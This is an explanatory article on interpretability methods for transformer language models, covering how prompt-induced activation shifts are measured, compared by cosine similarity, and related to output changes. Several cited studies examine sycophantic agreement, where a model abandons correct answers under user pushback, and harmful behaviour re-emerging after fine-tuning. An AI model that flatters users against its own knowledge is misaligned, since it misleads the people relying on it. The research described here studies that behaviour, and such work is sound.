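# Relating activation shifts to output changes in transformer language models

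## How a hidden state becomes a next-token probability

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that compute these probabilities through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. After each layer, the model has a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token position in the text. These vectors are called hidden states or activations. Changing the prompt changes both the hidden states and the probabilities. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, measure the change in hidden states to explain the change in probabilities.

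Some of the steps from a hidden state to the output are linear, meaning that adding a given vector to a step's input changes its output by the same amount whatever the input was, and adding twice the vector doubles the change. Several other steps are nonlinear, so the effect of shifting a hidden state depends on its starting value and need not be proportional to the size of the shift. If every step were linear, a single matrix multiplication would give the effect of any shift.

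### From token to probability

The model first looks up each input token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The token's row is its starting vector $h_0$, which has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries.

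Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector already there:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

The hidden state after layer $\ell$, written $h_\ell$, is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added so far. In layer $\ell$, the attention block adds $a_\ell$ and the feed-forward block adds $m_\ell$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this running total, which does no processing of its own. Because the hidden state is a sum, a researcher can split it, or the difference between two hidden states, into the contributions of single components.

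An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token position to another. A head multiplies the hidden state at the current position by one matrix to form a query. It multiplies the hidden states at the current and all earlier positions by two other matrices to form a key and a value for each position. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, is that position's score. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by a final matrix. This output would be linear in the hidden states if the weights were fixed, but the weights depend on the hidden states through a product and then an exponential, so attention as a whole is nonlinear.

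Information moves between token positions only through attention. A sentence added to the start of a prompt therefore affects a later token's hidden state through attention, layer after layer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes this process when it compares prompting with direct changes to activations.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a wider one, applies a fixed function $g$ to every entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original width. Both multiplications are linear, but $g$ is not. One simple choice of $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With this $g$, raising an entry from −3 to −1 has no effect on the output, while raising it from 0 to 2 increases the output of $g$ by 2.

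Modern transformers also normalise the vector to a standard size before each block and once more after the last layer. The rescaling factor depends on the vector, so this step is also nonlinear, though mildly. Elhage and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that normalisation becomes a linear map plus a constant if the analyst treats the scale as fixed. This shortcut is reasonable only when the two prompts being compared give vectors of about the same spread.

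After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the normalised hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, N(h_L))$$

where $N$ stands for the normalisation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the map from $h_L$ to the logits a linear readout. Strictly, only the multiplication by $W_U$ is linear, and the description fits the whole map only if the scale stays fixed.

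Most studies measure activations at the last position of the prompt, because the logits there determine the next token and no earlier position has access to the whole input. At the final layer, the hidden state at this position fully determines the next-token probabilities. At a middle layer, the probabilities also depend on the hidden states at earlier positions, which later attention blocks use and which also differ when the prompt differs. A shift in the last position's hidden state at a middle layer is therefore only part of the difference between two runs.

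Some recent models do not keep a single running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream several times the usual width, which acts as a set of parallel vectors for each position. The model mixes these vectors to form the input to each block, so anyone comparing hidden states has to choose between the whole set and the mixture that a block receives. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) replaces the plain sum with a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs. The model computes the weights for each token with a softmax, so the summation is no longer linear. The definitions below assume the ordinary residual stream and need adapting for models like these.

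### One question under three prompts

Suppose a chat model receives the question "Is working from home better than working in an office? Answer Yes or No." The system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's message, is the neutral "You are a helpful assistant." The model then receives the same question twice more, each time with one sentence added to the system prompt. All three prompts end with the same token, just before the model's answer, so the next token is the answer. The probabilities in the table are invented.

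| Prompt | Sentence added to the system prompt | P(Yes) | P(No) | P(any other token) | Log-odds of Yes over No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.22 |
| A | "The user prefers working from home." | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| B | "When in doubt, answer Yes." | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 1.39 |

Buchan (2026) used a similar set-up with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*. Buchan asked the model to say YES or NO to whether it agreed with a stated opinion, varying the framing of the request under the same neutral system prompt. Buchan also recorded hidden states at the last token before the model's answer.

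The prompt without an added sentence is the baseline prompt. The activation shift that instruction A causes is the hidden state under A minus the hidden state under the baseline, at the same layer and a matched position:

$$\delta_A = h_\ell(A) - h_\ell(\text{baseline})$$

and likewise $\delta_B$ for instruction B. A shift from one question reflects that question's wording as well as the instruction. Researchers therefore usually repeat the subtraction over many questions and average the results, which gives a mean shift.

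On the output side, the log-odds of Yes over No is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The softmax divides both by the same total, which cancels, so the log-odds equals a plain difference of logits:

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{No})$$

Both instructions multiply the odds by five, from 0.8 to 4, which adds 1.61 to the log-odds. The log-odds is a better unit here than the probability because equal changes to the logits produce equal changes in the log-odds. With only two possible answers, adding 0.5 to one answer's logit raises its probability from 50% to 62%, but from 95% to only 97%. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports this pattern in experiments on personas. As the strength of a vector added to the hidden states increased, the log-odds of the target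 behaviour rose roughly in a straight line, and its probability followed an S-shaped curve.

Log-odds between two tokens ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The KL divergence does not. It measures how far one whole distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

with the sum running over all tokens. It is zero only when the distributions match, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. If all tokens other than Yes and No count as one, the distribution under A lies 0.24 from the baseline and 0.02 from the distribution under B. The small remainder comes from B's having drawn more probability away from the other tokens, which the log-odds could not register.

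Steering means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to runs on other text. One continuation of "I hate you because" changed from an insult to a declaration of love. Activation patching means replacing a hidden state, or the output of one component, with its value from another run. For instance, one can put the baseline's value into the run under A to see whether the answer changes back.

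Instructions A and B had indistinguishable effects on the log-odds, but they may have worked differently inside the model. Instruction A is about the user's opinion, while B is about which word to favour when unsure. If the question were reversed to ask whether the office is better than home, A should lower the probability of Yes and B should still raise it. Buchan tested both sides of every topic for a similar reason. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and disagreed with the opposite statement at a comparable rate, which showed a stable preference for books rather than deference to the user.

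### Aligned, responsible, or the same mechanism

Now suppose that a researcher records $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ at some middle layer and finds that they point nearly the same way. It is tempting to conclude that the two instructions work by the same mechanism. That conclusion runs together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The two shifts are aligned. At a stated layer and position, $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ have nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.
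2. A shift accounts for the output change. The movement of the hidden state at that place, and not some other difference between the runs, produces the rise in log-odds.
3. The two prompts use the same mechanism. The same components do the same job under both prompts and so carry the effect of the instruction through to the answer.

Two directions in activation space can be aligned at one layer and not at another, so calling them aligned means little without naming the layer. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's agreement with users who were right and users who were wrong, in cases where the model knew the correct answer. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions that marked these two behaviours had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25.

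Alignment between two shifts also doesn't show that either shift accounts for a change in the output. Instructions A and B each add a sentence to the system prompt, and perhaps any added sentence moves the hidden state in a direction that has no effect on the choice between Yes and No. The two shifts would then share a component unrelated to the answer. A strong correlation with behaviour isn't enough to show causation either. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful advice under a system prompt instructing them to be malicious, then tried many other system prompts. The closer a prompt's hidden state was to the average from training, the more often harmful behaviour returned, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller of two models. Kwon and colleagues call their results correlational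 and say they don't establish that the similarity mediates the behaviour. That is the right reading, because they changed the prompts but never changed the hidden states directly.

Claiming that two instructions work through the same mechanism requires still more evidence. The closest real parallel to instructions A and B comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They took factual questions that a model answered correctly until a user objected, either by naming a wrong answer or by only asking "Are you sure?" Both objections made the model change its answer. They then patched attention heads one at a time to find which mattered. When they varied how the user stated an opinion, eight of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same. Between a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?", only four of the ten did, and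 the heads specific to the bare question appeared to suppress the original answer instead of promoting a new one. Four is still far more than expected by chance, since the Llama model they used has over 500 early heads. Whether two prompts use the "same mechanism" is therefore partly a matter of degree. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* When they specified the same task by instructions and by worked examples, between four and seven of the top twenty heads coincided in their Llama 3 models.

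Shifts in different directions also don't imply different mechanisms. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the heads that carry a stated opinion produce different outputs depending on which answer the user named. Two prompts that name different answers could therefore use the same heads for the same function and still cause shifts in different directions.

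## Measuring the shift that a prompt causes

To measure the shift that instruction A causes, a researcher writes pairs of prompts with and without the instruction, runs the model on every prompt, and stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. The mean shift is the hidden state with the instruction minus the hidden state without it, averaged over all pairs. The choice of prompts, layer and token position matters a good deal, so two careful researchers who choose differently can get vectors for the same behaviour that point in quite different directions.

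### Writing the prompt pairs

The two prompts in a pair should differ in only one respect. The easiest way to ensure this is to keep the question fixed and add a sentence. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) did this by adding formatting instructions to many requests. In one pair, the first prompt was a request for some facts about the footballer Lionel Messi, and the second added a requirement that the answer be in valid JSON, a data format.

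Prompt pairs often differ in more than the property being studied. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates a formality contrast with a request to draft a professional email about quarterly performance and a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. These prompts also differ in medium and reader, so the shift between them reflects all three differences. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) describes a stricter design, with 200 sentence pairs for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure.

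Sometimes no matched partner exists, for instance when a behaviour turns up in some of a model's answers and not in others. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common workaround, which is to take the mean over the examples that show the behaviour and subtract the mean over the whole dataset. If a fraction $q$ of the examples shows the behaviour, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means with and without it, then

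$$\mu_+ - \big(q\mu_+ + (1-q)\mu_-\big) = (1-q)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The workaround therefore gives a shorter vector in the same direction as subtracting $\mu_-$ does. A more serious problem with unpaired data is that the behaviour may be more common on some topics than others, in which case the difference also includes the topic. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to match each activation from one set with its nearest neighbour in the other and subtract. Similar activations probably belong to similar tokens, so the subtraction should leave mainly the difference in context. The resulting vectors will also tend to be short, because the method pairs activations that are close together.

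### Choosing the layer and position

Storing the hidden state at every layer takes few resources, so a researcher can store them all and decide which layer to analyse before seeing the results. People who build steering vectors usually choose a layer by how well steering works there. Stolfo and colleagues tried a range of layers on held-out requests, and *Persona Matters* (2026) reports using a layer about halfway through each model because earlier work had found middle layers most effective. This is sensible for steering but less so for measurement, because the largest effect found across layers in one sample tends to be larger than the effect at the same layer in the next sample. Averaging over layers can also mislead, because a direction can change from one layer to another.

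The shift is usually measured at the last token of the prompt. In a chat model, this token belongs to the template that marks the start of the model's turn, so it is the same in both prompts. Because an added sentence makes one prompt longer, positions should be matched by counting back from the end. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) numbers the template tokens after the user's text this way, so the numbering doesn't depend on prompt length. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), fixed positions frequently landed on padding or end-of-text tokens, and the researchers had to set the position separately for each model. Printing the token at the chosen position catches this mistake.

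Another quick check is to measure the shift at tokens that come before the added sentence. In an ordinary left-to-right model, the sentence can't affect those tokens, so their shift must be zero apart from rounding error. If it isn't, the two runs are misaligned or differ in some way the researcher didn't intend.

Some researchers instead average the activations over all positions in the prompt. The result depends less on any single token, but the average under instruction A includes the instruction's own tokens, which have no counterpart in the baseline, so part of the shift reflects only the presence of those words. Averaging only over tokens that both prompts share, such as those of the question, avoids this.

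### Reading the prompt or the answer

Researchers who study personas, the characters or traits a model can adopt, often record hidden states while the model writes its answer. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used one prompt to elicit a trait such as malice and another to suppress it. A second model judged the answers, and they kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended trait. They averaged the hidden states over the generated tokens and subtracted one average from the other. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a similar filter, which keeps a pair of answers only if the judge scores one at least 50 out of 100 for the trait and the other below 50.

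Answers are a poor place to measure what a prompt causes, although they are a natural place to look for traits that show up over whole paragraphs. The answers under the two prompts contain different words, and those words change the hidden states regardless of why the model wrote them. Filtering out answers that lack the trait also adds a selection effect. If an instruction works on 30 questions out of 100, the filtered mean describes only those 30. Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed the filter because the partly trained models they studied often failed to produce the trait, but a researcher who wants the average effect of an instruction should keep the failures.

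*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports extracting vectors at the last prompt token, at the first answer token and over the whole answer, then using only the last prompt token because it captures the model's state before generation. Steering results also give some support for this choice. In the comparison reported in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), the strongest vectors were those read at the last token of prompts without answers.

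Such choices can change the vector's direction substantially. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using seven types of prompt on the same items. For some types, they appended the answer to the question and took the hidden state at the answer token. For the others, they left the answer off, created the contrast with instructions or worked examples, and took the state at the end of the prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but vectors from all seven types shifted the logits in the intended direction on average, and by similar amounts. A low cosine between two published vectors may therefore come from how they were built.

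### Subtracting and averaging

Let $x_i$ be question $i$ under the baseline prompt and $x_i^A$ the same question under instruction A. At layer $\ell$ and position $p$, the shift for that question and the mean shift over $N$ questions are

$$\delta_{A,i} = h_{\ell,p}(x_i^A) - h_{\ell,p}(x_i), \qquad \bar\delta_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_{A,i}$$

The position $p$ marks the same role in both prompts, such as the last token, even if its index differs. If both conditions contain the same questions, the mean shift equals the difference between the two condition means, so pairing does not change the mean. Pairing does give a separate shift for each question, which shows whether the instruction has a consistent effect across questions.

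Suppose hidden states had two entries, and A moved them by (3, 1) on one question and by (1, −1) on another. The mean shift is (2, 0), because the changes in the second entry cancel. Stolfo and colleagues average shifts to cancel such differences between questions. Adding their mean shifts to prompts without the instruction raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%, so the shifts did capture part of each instruction.

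Researchers often rescale the result to length one so that, in steering, a separate coefficient alone sets the strength (*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, 2026). For measurement, it is better to keep the raw vector, because its length is needed to calculate the effect on the output, and anyone can rescale it later. Rescaling each shift before averaging can also change the direction of the mean, because short shifts then count as much as long ones. For the two shifts above, it gives roughly (0.83, −0.20), which points 13 degrees away from the raw mean.

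Another useful measure is the ratio of the mean shift's length to the average length of the $N$ individual shifts. The ratio is 1 if every question moves the hidden state in the same direction. It falls to about $1/\sqrt{N}$ if the individual shifts have similar lengths and unrelated directions, in which case the mean is mostly noise.

Some methods replace the mean of the differences with their first principal component, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this method but uses the mean because it is simpler. A principal component can work well as a classifier, but it may not match the prompt's average effect, and its sign is arbitrary.

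Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied too much to reveal any difference between prompt types. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from repeated samples had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another. These figures come from one model and one family of datasets, so a new study should estimate its own noise floor, which is the cosine similarity to expect between two independent estimates of the same direction.

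### What else an added sentence changes

Averaging over questions removes what is particular to each question, but not the effects that the added sentence has every time. Several of these effects are separate from the sentence's meaning. The sentence makes the prompt longer and moves every later token further from the start. It also draws some attention away from other tokens, since the attention weights must add up to one. If the baseline has no system prompt, adding one changes the format as well.

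An irrelevant sentence with the same number of tokens controls for much of this. Call the prompt with such a sentence C, for instance one stating that the user prefers tea to coffee. Subtracting its shift from that of A gives

$$\delta_A - \delta_C = h_\ell(A) - h_\ell(C)$$

The original baseline cancels out, so using the control amounts to choosing a better baseline. Turner and colleagues padded the shorter prompt to match the token count of the longer one, but filler isn't a sentence, so the measured shift still includes the effect of adding any sentence at all.

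Paraphrasing a prompt tests whether its effect comes from its meaning or its particular wording. If it comes from the meaning, "The user would rather work from home" should cause a shift close to $\delta_A$. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used five phrasings of each instruction for each of their 20 questions. Averaging over phrasings reduces the influence of any one wording.

Reversing the instruction helps isolate the effect of the stated preference. Let A′ be "The user prefers working in an office." Suppose the shift is $s + r$ under A and $s - r$ under A′, where $s$ is the effect the two sentences share and $r$ is the effect that depends on the preference. Then $r$ is half the difference between the shifts. This holds only roughly in a real model, because its layers are nonlinear and the words "home" and "office" still differ between the two prompts.

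To deal with such words, a researcher can build shifts for the surface features alone, for instance from sentences that mention a home without stating a preference, and remove those directions from the shift of interest. With $q_1, \dots, q_K$ as perpendicular unit vectors that span the surface directions, the cleaned shift is

$$\delta' = \delta - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\delta \cdot q_k)\, q_k$$

This also removes any genuine content that happens to lie along those directions, so it can overcorrect.

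### Nine ways to build a risk-taking direction

The most thorough comparison of constructions so far comes from Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They built directions for risk-taking in nine ways and tested them in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The nine methods fall into four families by the source of the contrast:

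- **Task instructions** tell the model to take or avoid risk in a named game.
- **Own choices** contain no written contrast. The researchers showed the model versions of the game with different stakes, ranked them by how much risk the model took, and subtracted the mean for the low half from the mean for the high half. (One of the two methods fitted a classifier instead.)
- **Risk descriptions** portray a person who, say, gambles or goes skydiving.
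- **Personality profiles** describe broad traits, such as being outgoing or careless, without mentioning risk.

They measured behaviour with two games from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the model states how many of 32 cards to turn over, given that some carry a penalty. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it states how many times to pump a balloon that may burst. They measured self-report with a 44-item personality questionnaire and a 30-item questionnaire about willingness to take specific risks. They scored all four measures from the probabilities of the answer tokens, without sampling any text.

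They added each direction to a band of middle layers, then subtracted it, and took the difference between the two results as the effect. They counted an effect only if it differed from the mean effect of eight random directions in the same model by more than 3.5 standard deviations of the random effects, and the difference had the intended sign. They repeated the measurement under 20 conditions that varied the wording or other details of construction, the layers, and an unrelated role given to the model. The table gives median effects in standard deviations of the random effects, with 95% intervals.

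| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 [3.4, 9.7] | Personality: 6.9 [3.3, 9.0]; risk: 33.4 [12.1, 56.9] |
| Own choices | 42.1 [27.7, 59.6] | 1.8 [0.9, 2.5] |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 [0.3, 1.1] | 6.6 [5.6, 10.0] |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 [0.3, 0.8] | 8.9 [6.2, 11.4] |

Directions from either kind of description changed what the models reported about themselves but not how they played the games. They passed the threshold in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, and in none of the 40 combinations with a game. Directions from the models' own choices changed how they played, passing in all 16 combinations with a game, but not what they reported about themselves. Only task instructions appeared to change both self-reports and play.

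Kocielnik and colleagues then asked how much of that behavioural effect came from surface cues. They built twelve control directions, including one from the contrast between "Always turn over many cards" and the same sentence with "few". This direction alone shifted behaviour in the card game more than the command to take maximum risks did (2.9 versus 1.9). Another control, which changed only the nouns and kept the number of objects fixed, had no more effect than a random direction. After they removed all twelve from the task-instruction directions, 32% of the behavioural effect remained (interval 18% to 47%), compared with 74% (69% to 80%) for the own-choice directions.

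The 32% comes from weighting each combination of direction and model by its precision. Dividing the mean effect after removal by the mean effect before gives 14% instead. On either estimate, the remaining effect was too small to pass the threshold at any steering strength Kocielnik and colleagues tried. The part of the effect that was removed wasn't necessarily spurious. In the card game, taking more risk consists of turning over more cards, so a direction for "many" may be part of following the instruction. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that such cues may express part of the intended policy.

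The own-choice directions had a large effect, but they kept only 7% [3, 13] of it when moved from one game to the other, so they probably don't represent a general appetite for risk. The high and low halves also contained games with different stakes, so the directions may partly represent how favourable the game is.

Comparing the families is complicated by where the researchers took the hidden states, which was the token just before the decision for task instructions and own choices, but neutral text for most of the descriptions. As a check, they gave the models the written contrasts as ordinary system prompts, which involves no choice of position. The methods fell in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.62 [0.33, 0.80], so position is unlikely to explain the weak behavioural effect of the descriptions. Own choices have no written form, so the check can't rule out an effect of position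 for them. The measurements also vary in quality. In the balloon game, valid answers received only about 4% of the probability, and on the risk questionnaire, scaling by random directions didn't make the models more comparable.

Even with these reservations, "the risk-taking direction" clearly does not sufficiently describe a vector in these models, because the same label covers both directions that change answers to a questionnaire and directions that change play in a single game.

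### What to record

Another researcher needs the following to reproduce a shift:

- the exact release of the model, its numerical precision and the chat template;
- the full text of every prompt, including the baseline and the control sentences, with token counts;
- the questions, how many there were, and which ones the researcher left out and why;
- the layer number, the total number of layers, and whether the count starts at zero, as it does for Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (layer 24 is 86% of the way through the Qwen model that Kocielnik and colleagues used, but 71% of the way through their Ministral model);
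- whether the hidden state comes from before or after that layer;
- the position by its role, such as "last token of the template", and the actual token found there;
- for shifts taken from answers, the sampling settings, the judge and its threshold, and how many answers passed;
- the order of subtracting, averaging and rescaling, and the raw length of the mean shift;
- the shift under each control, and any surface directions removed;
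- the individual shifts for all questions, saved as a file, so that others can recompute the mean and estimate its noise.

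## Comparing two shifts with cosine similarity

Written out for two shifts, with $\|\cdot\|$ for length, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\delta_A, \delta_B) = \frac{\delta_A \cdot \delta_B}{\|\delta_A\|\,\|\delta_B\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two shifts is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Its square is the share of either shift's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.5 means a share of one quarter.

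Suppose instructions A and B from the earlier example give a cosine of 0.5. Whether that is high or low depends on the set-up. In some set-ups two unrelated instructions would reach 0.5, and in others two measurements of the same instruction would fall short of it. To interpret the value, a researcher therefore needs to know what cosine to expect between unrelated shifts and between repeated measurements of one shift.

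### What unrelated directions would give

The simplest baseline is the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change their cosine, so we can assume the first vector lies along the first axis. If both have length one, the cosine is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ entries add up to one, so each square averages $1/d$, and each entry is equally likely to be positive or negative. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.016 for $d$ = 4,096. Some studies average absolute cosines, for which the chance level is about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$ instead of zero.

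Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used this reference for models that produce both text and images. They computed the shift for each of eight contrasts, such as sad to happy, once from sentences and once from images. In the middle layers of one model, UniAR, the two happy–sad shifts had a cosine of 0.47 and the two peaceful–chaotic shifts a cosine of 0.14, which are 30 and 9 standard deviations above zero. Yet at a cosine of 0.14, only 2% of each shift's squared length lies along the direction of the other. With thousands of dimensions, even a slight overlap is easy to detect, so a cosine above the level for random directions shows that two shifts are related but gives little information about how closely.

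Random directions are also too weak a baseline, because they spread evenly over all dimensions and real activations do not. In many models, a few entries of the hidden state vary far more than the rest, an unevenness called anisotropy. Two vectors that are both large in such an entry will have a strongly positive or negative cosine, whatever their other entries contain.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how much it matters by drawing random vectors with the same variances and correlations as real activations. In the table, the chance cosine is the value that 95% of these unrelated pairs stayed below. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. With $\lambda_i$ as the variances along the principal axes, it is

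$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

| Model | Largest entry's share of variance | Participation ratio | Chance cosine (95%) | Participation ratio after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 0.26 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 0.90 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 0.995 | 39 |

The typical cosine between two unrelated vectors drawn this way is about $1/\sqrt{PR}$, where the participation ratio $PR$ replaces $d$ in the earlier formula. The two are equal only if every direction has the same variance. For OLMo-3 this gives 0.15, about ten times the 0.016 for random directions. In Qwen, two directions that Reblitz-Richardson had built separately, for "ethics" and "moral", had an absolute cosine of 0.90. Unrelated vectors in the same model reach higher values, so this cosine is not evidence that the two directions are nearly identical.

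Qwen is an extreme case. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest entry held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. The figures also depend on token position, so a researcher has to compute them for the position in use.

Cosines are also hard to interpret at the last token of the chat template, the position that matters most here. There, Reblitz-Richardson found participation ratios between about 9 and 15 in four models, even though no single entry dominated in OLMo. The chance cosine was 0.41 in OLMo, 0.42 in Qwen and 0.51 in Llama, so a cosine of 0.5 between the shifts for A and B would be unremarkable in Llama and only moderately high in the other two.

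This reference also has a weakness, because it uses the way hidden states vary across prompts, and shifts from an added sentence may vary differently. A more direct reference, which takes a few more runs of the model, is the set of cosines between the shifts from several dozen unrelated added sentences. We can then see where the cosine between A and B falls within that set.

### Outlier entries, centring and the difference between states and shifts

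The usual fix for outlier entries is to divide each entry by its standard deviation before computing the cosine. For example, the shifts (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, nearly all of it due to the first entry. If the first entry has a standard deviation of 10 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, dividing gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.5. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) attributes this fix to Timkey and van Schijndel, who in 2021 called the few entries that dominate cosine similarity "rogue dimensions".

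The standard deviations should come from tokens at the same position and in the same format as the shifts. Reblitz-Richardson also leaves out attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first in a prompt, that receive much of the attention and often have huge activations. As the table shows, standardising greatly raised the participation ratios in Llama and Qwen. It helped much less at the last template token, raising Llama's ratio from about 10 to 14, because the variance there is concentrated in a few directions that don't line up with single entries.

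Standardising also changes what the cosine measures. It gives less weight to entries that vary a lot, but the model works with the raw hidden states, and those entries may matter a lot to later layers. Neither the raw nor the standardised cosine weights entries by their effect on the output, which requires an inner product built from the unembedding. Without one, it is sensible to compute both cosines. If they disagree, the raw value probably reflects a handful of entries.

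Hidden states share a large common component, so any two of them tend to have a high cosine similarity. Centring removes this component by subtracting the average hidden state from every hidden state. Zeng and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 between random text activations in the middle layers of UniAR. The average fell to 0.17 after they rescaled the activations to length one and centred them.

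Shifts don't need centring, because subtracting one hidden state from another already removes anything constant. For the same reason, you can't infer the cosine between two shifts from the cosine between two states. Suppose the hidden states under A and B are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and the baseline is (10, 0, 0). The states have a cosine of 0.99, but the shifts are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

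Two shifts can also be similar when their starting states are far apart. In UniAR, text and images occupy separate regions. The average state for happy images was 53 times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences, and even after centring, the happy images and happy sentences had a cosine of −0.34. The shifts from sad to happy were still partly similar in text and images, with the cosine of 0.47 reported above.

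### The shared-baseline effect

Subtracting a baseline removes the common component, but subtracting the same baseline from both conditions creates a new similarity. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be independent random vectors with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. They stand for the hidden states under A, under B and under the baseline, and they have nothing in common. The dot product of the two differences is

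$$(a-c)\cdot(b-c) = a\cdot b - a\cdot c - c\cdot b + c\cdot c$$

The first three terms average zero, because the vectors are independent, and the last averages $d\sigma^2$. Each difference has an expected squared length of $2d\sigma^2$, half from its own condition and half from the baseline. For large $d$, the cosine is therefore close to

$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{2d\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Two unrelated conditions give a cosine of about 0.5 because the differences $a - c$ and $b - c$ both contain $-c$. A noisier baseline $c$ raises the cosine further. If $c$ has four times the variance of $a$ and $b$, the expected cosine is 4/5.

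Biologists have seen the same effect in experiments that disturb cells in several ways and compare each result with untreated cells. *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods* showed in simulations that using one control measurement for three disturbances produced positive correlations between their estimated effects. Using a separate control for each disturbance removed the correlations.

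The same remedy applies to activation shifts. A researcher splits the questions at random into two groups, then measures the shift for A on one group and the shift for B on the other, computing each baseline mean from the same group as its shift. The two shifts then share no measurements. Each is noisier because it uses only half the data, so it helps to repeat the split many times and average the cosines.

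The effect is most serious when there are few questions or when the baselines come from a different set of prompts. If all prompts contain the same questions, subtraction cancels most of what is particular to each question, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand only for what is left. Averaging over more questions shrinks that remainder.

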